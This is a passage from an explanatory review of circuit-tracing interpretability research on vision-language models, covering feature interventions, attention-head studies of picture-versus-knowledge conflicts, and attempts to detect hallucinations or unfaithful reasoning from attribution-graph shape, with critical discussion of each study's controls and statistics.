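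This seems to contradict the tests with altered animals and logos, where models mostly gave the usual answer and ignored the picture. The results may differ because some unusual details are easier to see than others. A blue strawberry is blue all over, while a fifth leg changes only a small part of an animal and the model has to count to notice it. If that's right, models rely on learned expectations over the picture mainly when the visual evidence is weak. This would fit the explanation that Gemma 3 4B received or formed only a weak representation of the sixth finger, though neither study tested counting in this way.

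To find what keeps the picture from swaying a model's answer, Lietzow and colleagues studied cases where the model answered both colour questions correctly. They copied the output of one component at a time, at the last token, from the run with one question into the run with the other. Only 2.5% to 4.8% of attention heads stood out, mostly in the second half of the network. The researchers then zeroed the output of the heads that carried the answer. The table shows how often this changed a correct answer to the competing colour.

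| Model | Accuracy on the usual colour, altered picture | Usual-colour answers changed | Pictured-colour answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 17.7% | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 55.7% | 68.4% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 21.7% | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 32.4% | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 44.6% | 88.7% | 1.7% |

Lietzow and colleagues conclude that models follow the picture by default and that using stored knowledge depends on a small set of heads. This contrast is partly a result of how they chose the heads. They kept the picture the same and changed the question, which favours heads that respond to the wording. When they instead kept the question the same and changed the picture, removing the heads they found altered 1.8% to 40.6% of the answers that gave the pictured colour. Removing heads still affected stored-knowledge answers more on this test, but the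 difference was smaller.

The result does not seem limited to colour. On a set of strange scenes like those Ortu and colleagues used, the same procedure found most of the same heads. Removing the heads changed 38.1% to 59.3% of the answers based on stored knowledge and 3.7% to 14.3% of those based on the picture. Each model had only 17 to 33 usable examples, and the difference was not statistically significant for LLaVA-NeXT.

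Ortu and colleagues also found that attention heads affect the choice, but identified one group that favours the pictured word and another that favours the usual one. They reduced the first group's attention to the image and increased the second group's attention to the text. The share of cases in which the model favoured the usual word over the pictured one rose from 27% to 74% in LLaVA-NeXT and from 18% to 83% in Gemma 3 12B. The same kind of change to 100 random heads had little effect. The two papers differ on whether the model must have heads that favour the pictured word in order to choose it, and this experiment can't show which is right because it adjusted both groups together.

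Reducing the first group's attention to the image did not change accuracy on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if particular objects are in a picture. These heads therefore seem to matter when the picture and stored knowledge disagree, but not for visual perception in general.

The role of attention is a difficulty for circuit tracing. Ortu and colleagues found that the MLPs in LLaVA-NeXT tended to favour the usual word, while the attention layers tended to favour the pictured one. An attribution graph for the blue strawberry could show features for red and blue and how much each contributed to the answer. But a trace holds attention weights fixed, so it wouldn't explain them, and rescaling those weights was enough to change which word ranked higher in Gemma 3 12B.

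## Does changing a traced circuit change the answer?

Researchers calculate an attribution graph from a single run of the model without changing anything during that run, so the graph is a hypothesis about causes. If a hand feature activates a five feature, switching off the hand feature should weaken the five feature and lower the logit for "5". Ameisen and colleagues treat their graphs as hypotheses and test them by changing features in the model the graphs are meant to explain.

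### Setting a feature to a new value

To change a feature, Yang and colleagues choose a target value $v$ and subtract the feature's current activation $z$. They multiply the difference by the feature's decoder vector $d$ and add the result to the residual stream $h$ at the feature's layer and position:

$$\Delta z = v - z, \qquad h \leftarrow h + \Delta z\, d$$

A target of zero removes the feature, and a high target strengthens it. In circuit patching, the researcher changes a group of features at once, often to match a group from another trace.

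In the earlier invented graph, the hand feature had an activation of 4.0 and a decoder vector of (2, 1). Setting the activation to zero adds $-4.0 \times (2, 1) = (-8, -4)$ at the image token. The attention head passes a quarter of this, (−2, −1), to the last word. The five feature has an encoder vector of (0.5, 1), so its score drops by 2.0, from 2.9 to 0.9. The logit for "5" then falls from 7.25 to 3.25.

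In the local replacement model, with attention held fixed, this result is certain because it repeats the multiplication that produced the graph. *DifFRACT* makes the same point about its graphs for image generators to explain why it runs tests in the original network. There, the real MLPs process the altered vector, and a previously idle component might become active and make up for part of the loss.

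Ameisen and colleagues point out that, even in the original model, a test of a direct link between two features is almost bound to succeed if attention stays frozen, because the link is a fixed linear calculation. Testing indirect effects is more informative. If feature A activates B, and B activates C, the test is whether suppressing A also weakens C.

A test on Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that changing a traced circuit can alter one part of an answer and leave the rest mostly intact. When the model added 36 and 59, the graph had one path for the last digit of the sum and another for its approximate size. The researchers set the features for a number ending in 6 to the negative of their normal values. The features for the last digit of the sum weakened, those for its approximate size stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. An answer ending in 8 would make sense if the model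 had added 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, negating the features for the 9 should give an answer ending in 2, from adding 6 to 6, but the model answered 91.

Ameisen and colleagues also acknowledge that they choose the strength of their interventions by trial and error. Setting features to zero often changes the output too little, so they use negative values. When they add a feature from another prompt, they often set it well above its usual activation. They also typically try several ranges of layers and use the one with the largest effect. A successful test shows that the features can push the model in the expected direction, but not how much they contribute in an ordinary run.

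### From Mars to Earth

Yang and colleagues traced the prompt "This is the planet" with a picture of Mars and again with a picture of Earth. Then, using the Mars picture, they suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and activated the visual features for Earth found in the other trace. The later features and the final output changed to concepts related to Earth.

The change in the later features is more interesting because it is an indirect effect of the intervention. It suggests that visual features in the middle layers carry the planet's identity forward to the answer, which fits the unpatched Mars trace. But the researchers ran the experiment on the replacement model, with transcoders in place of the MLPs, so it doesn't show that the original Gemma 3 4B would respond the same way. They could have tested this, since the update only adds a vector to the residual stream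 and can be applied just as easily to the original model.

They also judged the outcome by inspecting the outputs, and they report no success rate across different pictures and no comparison with random features. They say the appendix contains detailed intervention experiments, but the supplement contains only traces. One swap is weak evidence for their claim that interventions prove the circuits are causal and controllable.

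Without a comparison, it's hard to know how much the graph contributed to the result. Activating enough Earth features might make the model write "Earth" even if every link between them in the graph were wrong. Random features would be a useful first control, but a weak one, because few of them have anything to do with planets. A stricter control would use features that are active on the Earth picture but have little influence in the Earth graph. If those worked equally well, the researcher could have chosen features just as effectively from a list of active ones, without tracing the circuit.

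The experiment also suppressed the Mars features and activated the Earth features at the same time. Suppressing the Mars features alone would show whether the model depends on them to write "Mars", and activating the Earth features alone would show whether they can override the picture. These changes can have very different effects. In *DifFRACT*, suppressing the dog features in FLUX.1[schnell] on prompts that asked for a dog removed the dog from 29 of 36 images but produced a cat in only one. Getting a cat more often (in 36.1% of images) also required reversing a feature that normally suppresses cat features. Activating the Earth features may similarly account for much of the effect of the Mars patch.

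Studies of this kind of swap can report success rates and random controls, as Birardi and Paulo did when they exchanged one US state for another in Gemma 2 2B.

### What a controlled comparison can reveal

*DifFRACT* also describes a stricter test. FLUX tends to draw familiar objects in their usual colour, so a request for a white stop sign often produces a red one. The researchers suppressed a feature for red and three other features, varying only how they chose those three. They made 30 images for each of eight prompts under each condition, and an annotator judged the images without knowing the condition.

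| Features suppressed | Images with the requested colour | Images with the object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Red feature and three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Red feature and three that stand out against a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Red feature and three that tend to be active with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Red feature and three chosen from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

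Using the graph's features raised the result from 36.2% in the unmodified model to 82.1%. But choosing features that tend to be active together with the red one, which requires no tracing, did nearly as well. The difference of 5.4 percentage points was not statistically significant, so the rise alone is not strong evidence for the graph. The graph's clearer advantage was that using its features destroyed fewer objects. The same comparison on two other image generators, FLUX.1[dev] and SD3.5-medium, favoured the graph more strongly on both measures, though a vision-language model did all the judging in those tests.

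A similar comparison would be especially useful for the six-fingered hand, for which Yang and colleagues describe no intervention. In the original Gemma, a researcher could suppress the feature that combines the look of a hand with the number five, and see which number replaces 5. If the logit for "6" rose more than those for "4" and "7", the model probably had some evidence of the sixth finger, but the hand feature outweighed it. If all three rose equally, the evidence was probably missing or too weak to use. Repeating the test on a normal hand would show whether the intervention favours "6" for an unrelated reason.

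### How well do graphs predict the effects of changes?

A few successful interventions don't show how often a graph's links are right. Ameisen and colleagues measured this more systematically in text models with cross-layer transcoders.

Their replacement model chose the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the two models would probably agree more often on words that are easier to predict. Yang and colleagues don't report this figure for Gemma, so it's unclear how closely the model they altered resembles the one they wanted to explain.

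Ameisen and colleagues tested the links in the graphs for 20 prompts by switching off each feature in the original model and recording how much the later features changed. They compared these changes with the influence between each pair of features in the graph, summed over all the paths connecting them. The Spearman correlation was 0.72, on a scale where 1 means two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Features with a strong influence in the graph therefore usually had a strong effect in the model.

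The researchers kept attention frozen, so some of the agreement comes from direct links that were almost certain to pass the test. They also compared absolute sizes, so the correlation doesn't show whether the graph correctly identifies one feature as promoting or suppressing another. This matters for the six-fingered hand, because one of the two explanations depends on hand features suppressing the evidence for six.

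*DifFRACT* reports a related test with per-layer transcoders, the kind that both groups trained for Gemma. For each graph, the researchers removed the 30 most influential features from the original network, one at a time, and measured the effect on the others. They let the rest of the network, including its attention, respond normally.

| Network | Transcoders | Features traced | Mean Spearman correlation |
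|---|---|---|---|
| Text model (Ameisen and colleagues) | Cross-layer | Text | 0.72 |
| FLUX.1[schnell] | Per-layer | Image | 0.68 |
| FLUX.1[schnell] | Per-layer | Text | 0.55 |
| FLUX.1[dev] | Per-layer | Image | 0.62 |
| SD3.5-medium | Per-layer | Image | 0.58 |

These correlations are high enough for a graph to be useful in deciding what to test, but too low to trust every link. In FLUX.1[schnell], pairs of features with similar predicted influence could differ in their actual effect by a factor of ten or more, mainly when the predicted influence was low or moderate. The strongest links were more reliable.

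Ameisen and colleagues also made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, then compared the effects on later layers. One layer after the change, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The agreement became much worse over further layers, and the effects diverged more in size than in direction. Per-layer transcoders gave similar directions. Their error was smaller one layer after the change but built up slightly faster over several layers.

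If Gemma behaves similarly, traced paths will be less reliable when they cross many layers. The model has 34 layers, and a path from an early visual feature to the answer may cross most of them. A claim that an early texture feature led to a wrong word would therefore need more checking than a claim about the last few layers. Still, Ameisen and colleagues found that most of their targeted interventions worked as expected, so a circuit's main outline can be right even when many of its details are wrong.

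Neither paper on Gemma 3 4B reports any of these three measurements, and there seem to be none for any other vision-language model. The results for text models and image generators make it plausible that the Gemma graphs are informative, but they can't replace a test on Gemma, because features on image tokens might behave differently from those on words. Researchers can run all three measurements with the transcoders that Yang and colleagues have released.

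### Removing parts of the picture

Damianos and colleagues changed the picture instead of the features. For nouns and adjectives in captions of Flickr30K photographs, they used transcoder features to score how much each patch of the picture contributed to the word. They did the same with SAE features. They then set the 1, 5 or 10 highest-scoring patches to zero, ran the model again and calculated two differences:

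$$\Delta p = p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{ablated}}, \qquad \Delta H = H_{\text{original}} - H_{\text{ablated}}$$

$p$ is the probability of the word, and $H$ is the entropy of the model's prediction, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more words. If the model gives "dog" 80% and "cat" 20%, and removing some patches makes them equally likely, then $\Delta p$ is 0.3. The entropy rises from 0.50 to 0.69, so $\Delta H$ is −0.19.

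In the examples Damianos and colleagues show, removing the patches chosen with transcoders caused a larger drop in the word's probability and a larger rise in entropy than removing those chosen with SAEs. The transcoder patches also corresponded better to the word. The researchers conclude that transcoders give stronger and more stable effects.

However, they present these results only as individual examples and don't report averages, the number of captions tested, or how much the effects varied, which we'd need to know to call them more stable. They also don't remove random patches for comparison. Setting a patch to zero gives the model an unusual input, which could disturb the prediction even if the patch had nothing to do with the word. Removing random patches would show how large that disturbance is. Removing random patches from the same object would be a harder comparison, since a good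 method should do better than just finding the dog.

The scoring formula gives another reason for caution. These are the scores behind the researchers' map of important image tokens. In symbols, each feature contributes $f_i\,(d_i \cdot g)$, where $f_i$ is its activation, $d_i$ is its decoder vector and $g$ is the gradient (how much the word's logit would change for a small change in the MLP's output). Within one layer, if a patch's score is a plain sum of these, as the formula suggests, it simplifies to:

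$$\sum_i f_i\,(d_i \cdot g) = \Big(\sum_i f_i\, d_i\Big) \cdot g = (\hat{y} - b_{\text{dec}}) \cdot g$$

The individual features no longer appear, leaving only the reconstructed MLP output $\hat{y}$ minus the learned constants $b_{\text{dec}}$. Because the SAEs and transcoders reconstruct the same MLP outputs almost equally well, any difference between their maps must come from the constants and the small reconstruction errors. Neither has much to do with whether transcoders follow the model's computation better than SAEs do. A researcher could make a very similar map from the real MLP outputs without using any features, and that map would have been a natural baseline.

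The patch experiment therefore mainly tests a way of locating important regions and provides little evidence about the circuits. To test a circuit, a researcher could remove the patches at the start of a traced path and check whether the features along that path weaken in the order the graph implies, while features on other paths stay the same.

### Questions that don't need the picture

Damianos and colleagues also paired photographs with unrelated questions, such as "What is 20 + 30?", in an experiment they call False Visual Grounding. They again used transcoders to choose the most important image patches and set them to zero. The answer's probability and entropy hardly changed. They take this as a sign that the method responds to meaningful visual information and doesn't assign importance to the picture indiscriminately.

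The near-zero change doesn't support that conclusion, because it follows from the design of the experiment. If the model ignores the photograph, removing any ten patches will leave the answer unchanged, even if they were chosen at random. A method that wrongly assigned great importance to part of the photograph would therefore produce the same result. Damianos and colleagues also observe that the chosen patches had no clear visual connection to the answer, but no part of an ordinary photograph would have a clear visual connection to the sum of 20 and 30, and the ranking would select ten patches even if none affected the answer.

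The result is more useful as a check on the caption experiment. It suggests that setting a few patches to zero doesn't disrupt the model's output in general, so the drops for caption words are less likely to be a side effect of the damaged picture. The check is only partial, because the model is probably very confident about simple sums and capital cities, and a confident answer is harder to disturb than a caption word, which may have several reasonable alternatives.

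The sparse links from the image tokens to the answer in the attribution graphs are better evidence, because the method would have failed the test if it had produced strong links, and it could have done so. How much this evidence counts depends on how many weak links the researchers pruned. Adding up the influence of all 256 image embeddings before pruning, for both the unrelated questions and the captions, would measure the image's influence instead of only illustrating it with example graphs.

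That total would also allow a more demanding test, using questions that depend on the picture to different degrees. A researcher could trace each answer, then replace the whole picture with plain grey and measure how much the answer's probability changes. If the graphs measure visual influence correctly, the answers with the most influence from the image should usually change the most. The six-finger prompt would be a good case to include because its trace shows a direct path from the image embeddings to "5". If the model still answered 5 with the grey picture, the words "number of fingers" would be enough to produce that answer.

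## Can the shape of a trace reveal a hallucination?

To read a circuit, someone first has to name its features, which is slow and easy to get wrong. Damianos and colleagues tested a way to use traces without naming features. They measured properties of each graph's shape, such as how far its paths reach and how evenly activity is spread over features, and trained a small classifier to predict from these measurements whether the answer was a hallucination.

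There is some reason to expect the shape of a trace to reveal a hallucination. If the picture comes before the question, an answer based on the picture needs information from image tokens far back in the sequence. An answer based on habit could draw mostly on the last few words, which would give it a more local graph. But this difference can't hold for every error. Yang and colleagues found a direct path from the image embeddings to the wrong answer "5" for the six-fingered hand, so that answer might look well supported by this measure.

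### Five measurements of a graph

The 150 questions came from *HaloQuest* (Wang, Bingham and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of 7,748 questions about real and computer-generated pictures, designed to provoke hallucinations. Some questions have a false premise, such as asking what colour a dog's collar is when the dog isn't wearing one. Others depend on a detail that is hard to see or count, or ask for something the picture doesn't show. The chat version of Gemma 3 4B answered the questions, and GPT-5 labelled 100 answers as hallucinated and 50 as correct.

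Damianos and colleagues traced the answers with their own transcoders and described the paths in each graph with five numbers:

- Path depth is the average number of nodes on a path.
- Layer span is the number of layers between the two ends of a path.
- Token distance is the number of positions between the two ends.
- Contribution entropy measures how evenly the activation is spread over features.
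- Top-1 feature fraction is the share of the activation that belongs to the most active feature.

The entropy is calculated from each feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

For example, if three features have shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the entropy is 1.04 with natural logarithms. Raising $e$ to that power gives 2.8, the effective number of features. Three equally active features would give 3, so the activation here is slightly uneven. The top-1 fraction is 0.5.

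The table gives the averages for the two groups. The last column shows how much each measurement influenced the classifier, ignoring direction.

| Measurement | Correct answers | Hallucinated answers | Influence on the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path depth | 3.138 | 3.129 | 0.02 |
| Layer span | 32.30 | 32.34 | 0.27 |
| Token distance | 69.6 | 64.5 | 0.43 |
| Contribution entropy | 3.748 | 3.705 | 0.15 |
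| Top-1 feature fraction | 5.02% | 5.31% | 0.20 |

Paths in hallucinated answers were about five tokens shorter, and their activation was slightly more concentrated. Damianos and colleagues conclude that hallucinations involve more local interactions and rely more on a few features. The differences are in that direction, but they are too small to identify a hallucinated answer from a single graph. If the logarithm is natural, the entropies correspond to about 42 effective features for correct answers and 41 for hallucinated ones.

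### From measurements to a prediction

A classifier can combine several weak differences. Damianos and colleagues used logistic regression, which multiplies each measurement $x_j$ by a learned weight $w_j$, adds a constant $b$ and converts the total into a probability:

$$P(\text{hallucinated}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1x_1 + \cdots + w_5x_5)}}$$

They used five-fold cross-validation, dividing the answers into five parts, training on four and testing on the fifth, and repeating this until they had tested on every part.

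The classifier's AUC (also called AUROC) was 0.68, so it would rank a hallucinated answer above a correct one about 68% of the time. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on hallucinated answers and on correct ones, was 0.60. This measure is fairer than ordinary accuracy here because calling every answer a hallucination would be right two-thirds of the time.

Damianos and colleagues compare these scores with a random classifier that scored 0.55 on both measures. Random guessing should average 0.50, but with 100 answers in one group and 50 in the other, the AUC of random scores has a standard deviation of about 0.05, so chance could easily produce 0.55. A score of 0.68 is hard to explain by chance alone, so the graphs probably differ in some way between the two groups.

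The size of the signal is much less certain. The paper reports an AUC of 0.68 ± 0.02, but a standard approximation for groups of this size gives a much wider 95% interval of roughly 0.59 to 0.77. The paper doesn't explain what the 0.02 measures. It would be surprisingly small for the variation between folds, since each fold has about 30 answers and its AUC should vary by about 0.10 through sampling alone.

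The influence scores raise another doubt. Layer span had the second-largest influence, although its averages were almost identical and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Layer span may help only in combination with another measurement, or the classifier may have fit chance patterns in a small dataset.

The differences in token distance, entropy and top-1 fraction were significant at p < 0.01, but it's unclear what the test counted as one observation. The paper describes a comparison between computation paths, and a single graph contains many paths. If the test treated each path as independent, it would greatly overstate the evidence, because paths from the same answer share a picture, a question and many features.

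If the test counted answers instead, with groups of 100 and 50, a difference would have to be about 0.45 standard deviations to reach p < 0.01. For token distance, the standard deviation between answers could then be at most about 11 tokens. That seems low for open-ended questions, unless all the answers were short. Damianos and colleagues don't report the standard deviations, so we can't check whether it was that low.

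### What else could the classifier have learned?

Even a real difference between the graphs might have little to do with how the model uses the picture. The most obvious alternative explanation is answer length. Suppose someone asks about the missing collar. A hallucinated answer can be as short as "The collar is red", while a correct answer has to explain that there is no collar. If the researchers traced words throughout each answer, the later words of a long answer would be further from the picture and the question, so correct answers would have a greater token distance just because they were longer. Token distance had the most influence on the classifier, and it was greater for correct answers.

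A study of other vision-language models suggests that length can carry a signal of this kind. He, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Graph Probing of Vision–Language Models*, trained classifiers to detect hallucinations in MHaluBench, another hallucination dataset. They included two controls that used only the text:

| Information given to the classifier | InternVL3-1B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
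|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the text | 50.0% | 63.3% | 64.2% |
| Average word vector of the question and answer | 66.4% | 65.4% | 64.9% |
| Graph of the model's neurons | 78.9% | 91.0% | 90.8% |

These figures are ordinary accuracy, so they aren't directly comparable with the balanced accuracy of 0.60 on HaloQuest. But they show why a text-only control matters. The graph clearly beat both controls in this study, and Damianos and colleagues report no such comparison for their graph.

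The success of these graphs doesn't carry over to attribution graphs, because the two are very different. He et al. connect neurons within a layer when their activity rises and falls together across tokens, without tracing causes. Their classifier is also given each neuron's identity, so it can learn that particular neurons matter. The five measurements from Gemma don't include this information.

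The type of question could also affect the classifier's score. In HaloQuest's evaluation set, 304 questions have a false premise, 183 are visually challenging and 121 lack sufficient context. If Gemma hallucinates more often on one type, and the wording of that type affects the graph, the classifier could score above chance by detecting the question type instead of the hallucination. Damianos and colleagues don't give the mix of types in their 150 examples or the results for each type. They could check for this effect by training the classifier on two types and testing it on the third.

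Errors in the labels are a smaller concern. When Wang and colleagues used Gemini to grade answers, it agreed with human raters 93.4% to 95.3% of the time, depending on the instructions. If GPT-5 did equally well, about 7 to 10 of the 150 labels would be wrong. Random mistakes would usually make the classifier look worse than it is. But if GPT-5 tended to accept longer or more cautious answers, the classifier might learn the same tendency and look better than it is.

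A sixth measurement, the total influence of the image tokens, would make the result easier to interpret because it reflects visual support more directly than token distance does. If it predicted hallucinations better than the other five, that would support the idea that hallucinated answers use the image less. If it didn't predict them at all, the result would need a different explanation.

### What the score would mean in use

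Suppose that a company sets the classifier to catch 60% of hallucinations at the cost of flagging 40% of correct answers. These invented rates match the reported balanced accuracy of 0.60. If 100 of every 1,000 answers are hallucinated, the result is:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated answers | 60 | 40 |
| Correct answers | 360 | 540 |

One in seven of the 420 flagged answers would be a hallucination, a small improvement on the one in ten that someone would find by checking answers at random. The classifier would also miss 40 hallucinations, which make up about 7% of the answers it passed.

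Tracing is also slow. Yang and colleagues needed 20 minutes per graph, and at that rate 1,000 graphs would take about two weeks on one GPU. Tracing may be faster with the transcoders and settings that Damianos and colleagues used, but the method would still need to be much more accurate to justify the time. They call their results preliminary and don't claim to compete with detectors that use the model's output.

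### Detecting errors from graphs in language models

The same idea has worked better on text, with far more data. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) used transcoders to trace each reasoning step that Llama 3.1 8B writes before its final answer, and trained a classifier to decide whether the step was correct.

Their classifier used many more measurements than the Gemma classifier, including the number of active features, their distribution across layers, the density of connections and the shortest path from the prompt to the output. It was also more flexible because it combined many small decision trees instead of adding up weighted measurements. The tasks were true-or-false expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. The table gives the AUC on each task.

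| Task tested | Steps in the dataset | Incorrect steps | Best method without graphs | Graph classifier trained on the same task | Graph classifier trained on one other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false expressions | 126,624 | 0.2% | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.46 to 0.62 |
| Arithmetic | 155,434 | 1.2% | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.55 to 0.70 |
| GSM8K | 8,737 | 6.6% | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.44 to 0.57 |

The arithmetic result is strong evidence that attribution graphs can contain information about errors. On the less uniform GSM8K problems, the score was close to Gemma's 0.68. When the classifier was trained on true-or-false expressions, it ranked GSM8K steps slightly worse than chance. Training on all three tasks brought the GSM8K score back to 0.71, so one classifier can handle several kinds of error if it has seen examples of each.

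This is a concern for HaloQuest, whose questions provoke different kinds of mistakes. Accepting a false premise might leave a different pattern in the graph than miscounting objects does, and a classifier would have only 50 correct and 100 hallucinated answers from which to learn all the patterns. It might also fail on ordinary captions.

The shape of the connections contributed little to the arithmetic score. Zhao and colleagues removed one group of measurements at a time. The AUC fell from 0.925 to 0.909 without the measurements of connections and paths, to 0.883 without those of individual nodes' activation and influence, and to 0.896 without a third group that includes the probability of the model's top token and the entropy of its output. So part of the classifier's success came from how confident the model was, not just from the graph's shape.

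The main results use a graph from the end of each step, when the model has already written the wrong number and can process it as text. Using a graph from just before the step lowered the arithmetic score to 0.86, which was still better than the methods without graphs. Some sign of the error therefore seems to be present before the model writes it.

Even the best of these classifiers would raise many false alarms. To catch 95% of incorrect arithmetic steps, it had to flag 37% of the correct ones. In 1,000 steps with 12 errors, it would catch about 11 of the errors and flag about 370 correct steps. Zhao and colleagues say the method takes too much computation to be a practical checker and present it as a way to study errors.

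*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed by tracing only the most informative tokens in each sentence. The method is meant to detect unfaithful reasoning rather than hallucinations. Written reasoning is unfaithful when it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer, even if every statement in it is true.

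The method builds one graph of the reasoning from the traced circuits and another from the model's internal vectors for the written sentences. Two small trained networks first put the circuits and vectors into a comparable form. A fixed formula then measures the distance between the two graphs, and a large distance suggests unfaithful reasoning. The second graph provides something to check the circuit against, which the HaloQuest classifier lacks.

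On four sets of questions with human labels, the new method was right 69% to 78% of the time. It scored 78% on factual questions and 77% on algebra problems, compared with 68% and 63% for the method of Zhao and colleagues, which ran out of memory on the other two sets. A language model that read only the written reasoning did nearly as well on the algebra problems, at 73.7%, but scored between 52.9% and 70.2% on the other three sets.

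Detectors again transferred unevenly between types of question. A detector that Shen and colleagues trained on biomedical questions did as well on logic questions as one trained on logic. But most transfers involving the algebra problems kept less than half of the usual F1 score, which combines the share of unfaithful cases caught with the share of flagged cases that are unfaithful. Selecting tokens cut peak memory use by about half, though the method still requires a set of transcoders for the model.

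### Cheaper signals in vision-language models

A trace should be judged against signals that are much easier to obtain. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these signals on 1,000 of POPE's questions about whether an object is in a picture. The table shows how well each signal separated correct answers from wrong ones, measured by AUC.

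| Signal | LLaVA-1.5 7B | PaliGemma 3B | Qwen2-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| How focused the attention to the picture is | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Probe on the internal vectors of one layer | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

Knowing whether a model's attention was focused on one part of a picture or scattered across it was no better than guessing at predicting the model's reliability, although we might expect focused attention to be a good sign. A more complex classifier that used attention from all 32 layers of LLaVA reached 0.725, so attention did contain some information about errors, but not in a form that someone could see on a map of the picture.

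The probe did far better in two of the three models, and it needs only one run of the model and a simple classifier. But for PaliGemma, the answer's probability did better than the probe on VQAv2's questions about photographs (0.892 compared with 0.795) and on TextVQA's questions about text in pictures (0.859 compared with 0.806). Across all models and datasets, the probe did better than the answer's probability in 7 of 12 comparisons.

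These scores can't be compared directly with Gemma's 0.68, because the models and the questions differ. Yes-or-no questions about objects may well be easier for a probe than the varied questions in HaloQuest. In the arithmetic study, probes on Llama's internal vectors scored only 0.54, while the graph classifier scored 0.92. Those probes may have been poor, since on two of the three tasks the linear version worked best on the vectors that enter the first layer, before the model has done any reasoning. The graph might still add information that a good probe misses, but testing this would require running both on the same answers.

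A controlled version of the HaloQuest test could use pairs of pictures with the same question. One picture might show a dog with a red collar and the other the same dog without a collar. The researcher would ask what colour the collar is and keep the pairs where the model answers "red" both times. The question, answer and length would be identical, but only the first picture would support the answer. If the five measurements still separated supported from unsupported answers in new pairs, length and question type couldn't be the reason. Testing a probe and the answer's probability on the same pairs would show whether tracing was worth the extra work.

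## What can a trace leave out?

The graphs behind the HaloQuest classifier, like all attribution graphs, contain only part of what the model computed. If a hallucination comes from a missing part, the researcher may blame the nearest feature in the graph. The risk and the remedy depend on the kind of omission.

### Why the model looked where it did

Suppose a picture shows a blue car on the left and a red car on the right. The model recognises both colours correctly but attends to the wrong car, so it says the left-hand car is red. A trace could show a strong path from red features on the right-hand car to the answer, but it wouldn't show why the model attended to that car, because it holds attention fixed. A reader might wrongly conclude that the red features are too strong.

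Ameisen and colleagues encountered this problem when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The model answered B. The graph traced the answer to the letter "B" and to a feature on the tokens after it, but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. In a separate investigation, the researchers found three features that seemed to be active on correct options, and interventions showed that they were crucial to the answer. The researchers report many other cases in which fixed attention made the graphs "essentially useless".

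Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, returned to this question with a method that explains the attention itself. An attention head scores each position it could take information from, then turns the scores into weights. The score depends on the vector at the position that gathers the information, called the query, and the vector at the position that might supply it, called the key:

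$$\text{score}(q, k) = x_q^\top\, W_{QK}\, x_k$$

The matrix $W_{QK}$ comes from training. If SAEs split both vectors into features, the score splits into one term for each pair of features, plus some terms for constants and errors. A query feature with activation $a_i$ and decoder vector $v_i$, paired with a key feature with activation $a_j$ and decoder vector $v_j$, contributes:

$$a_i\, a_j\, (v_i^\top\, W_{QK}\, v_j)$$

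For example, if the activations are 3 and 2 and the part in brackets is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. Weights depend exponentially on scores, so this multiplies the position's weight relative to the others by $e^3$, or about 20.

The researchers also needed to know which heads carried each edge of the graph. The number of routes through attention heads between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and calculating edges only between neighbouring layers. But this loses the main benefit of transcoders, which is that they keep the calculation through the MLPs linear. Without that linearity, the results may apply only to the prompt under study.

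For the question about the war, the heads that carried the answer tended to attend to positions with a "correct answer" feature, especially when the prompt called for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers tested this by weakening the feature on option B and strengthening it on A or C, and report that the results supported their explanation. They couldn't work out in detail how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

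Another of their examples shows how misleading a graph without attention can be. Haiku answered "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when the question said red. In both graphs, the features behind the answer received strong input from fairly generic features on the word "banana", which didn't explain why the answers differed. The difference came from two sets of attention heads, one that attended to "banana" when the stated colour matched it and another that did so when the colour didn't match. Replacing "yellow" with "red" only in the input to these heads was enough to change the answer to "No".

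A vision-language model might use similar heads to check a question against a picture, such as whether a dog's collar is red. Finding them in Gemma 3 4B would require SAEs for each layer that work on image tokens as well as text. If every position had 48 active features, a single head attending from one word to 256 image tokens would involve about 590,000 feature pairs. Kamath and colleagues sort the pairs by size to make such lists manageable. But a position also gains attention when others lose it, so negative pairs can matter too, and the researchers still have to look for the important ones by hand.

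Gemma also rotates its query and key vectors according to their positions, so some of the attention score comes from position rather than from any feature. Kamath and colleagues say their approach can extend to such models. The extension would matter for pictures, where an error may depend on which object is on the left.

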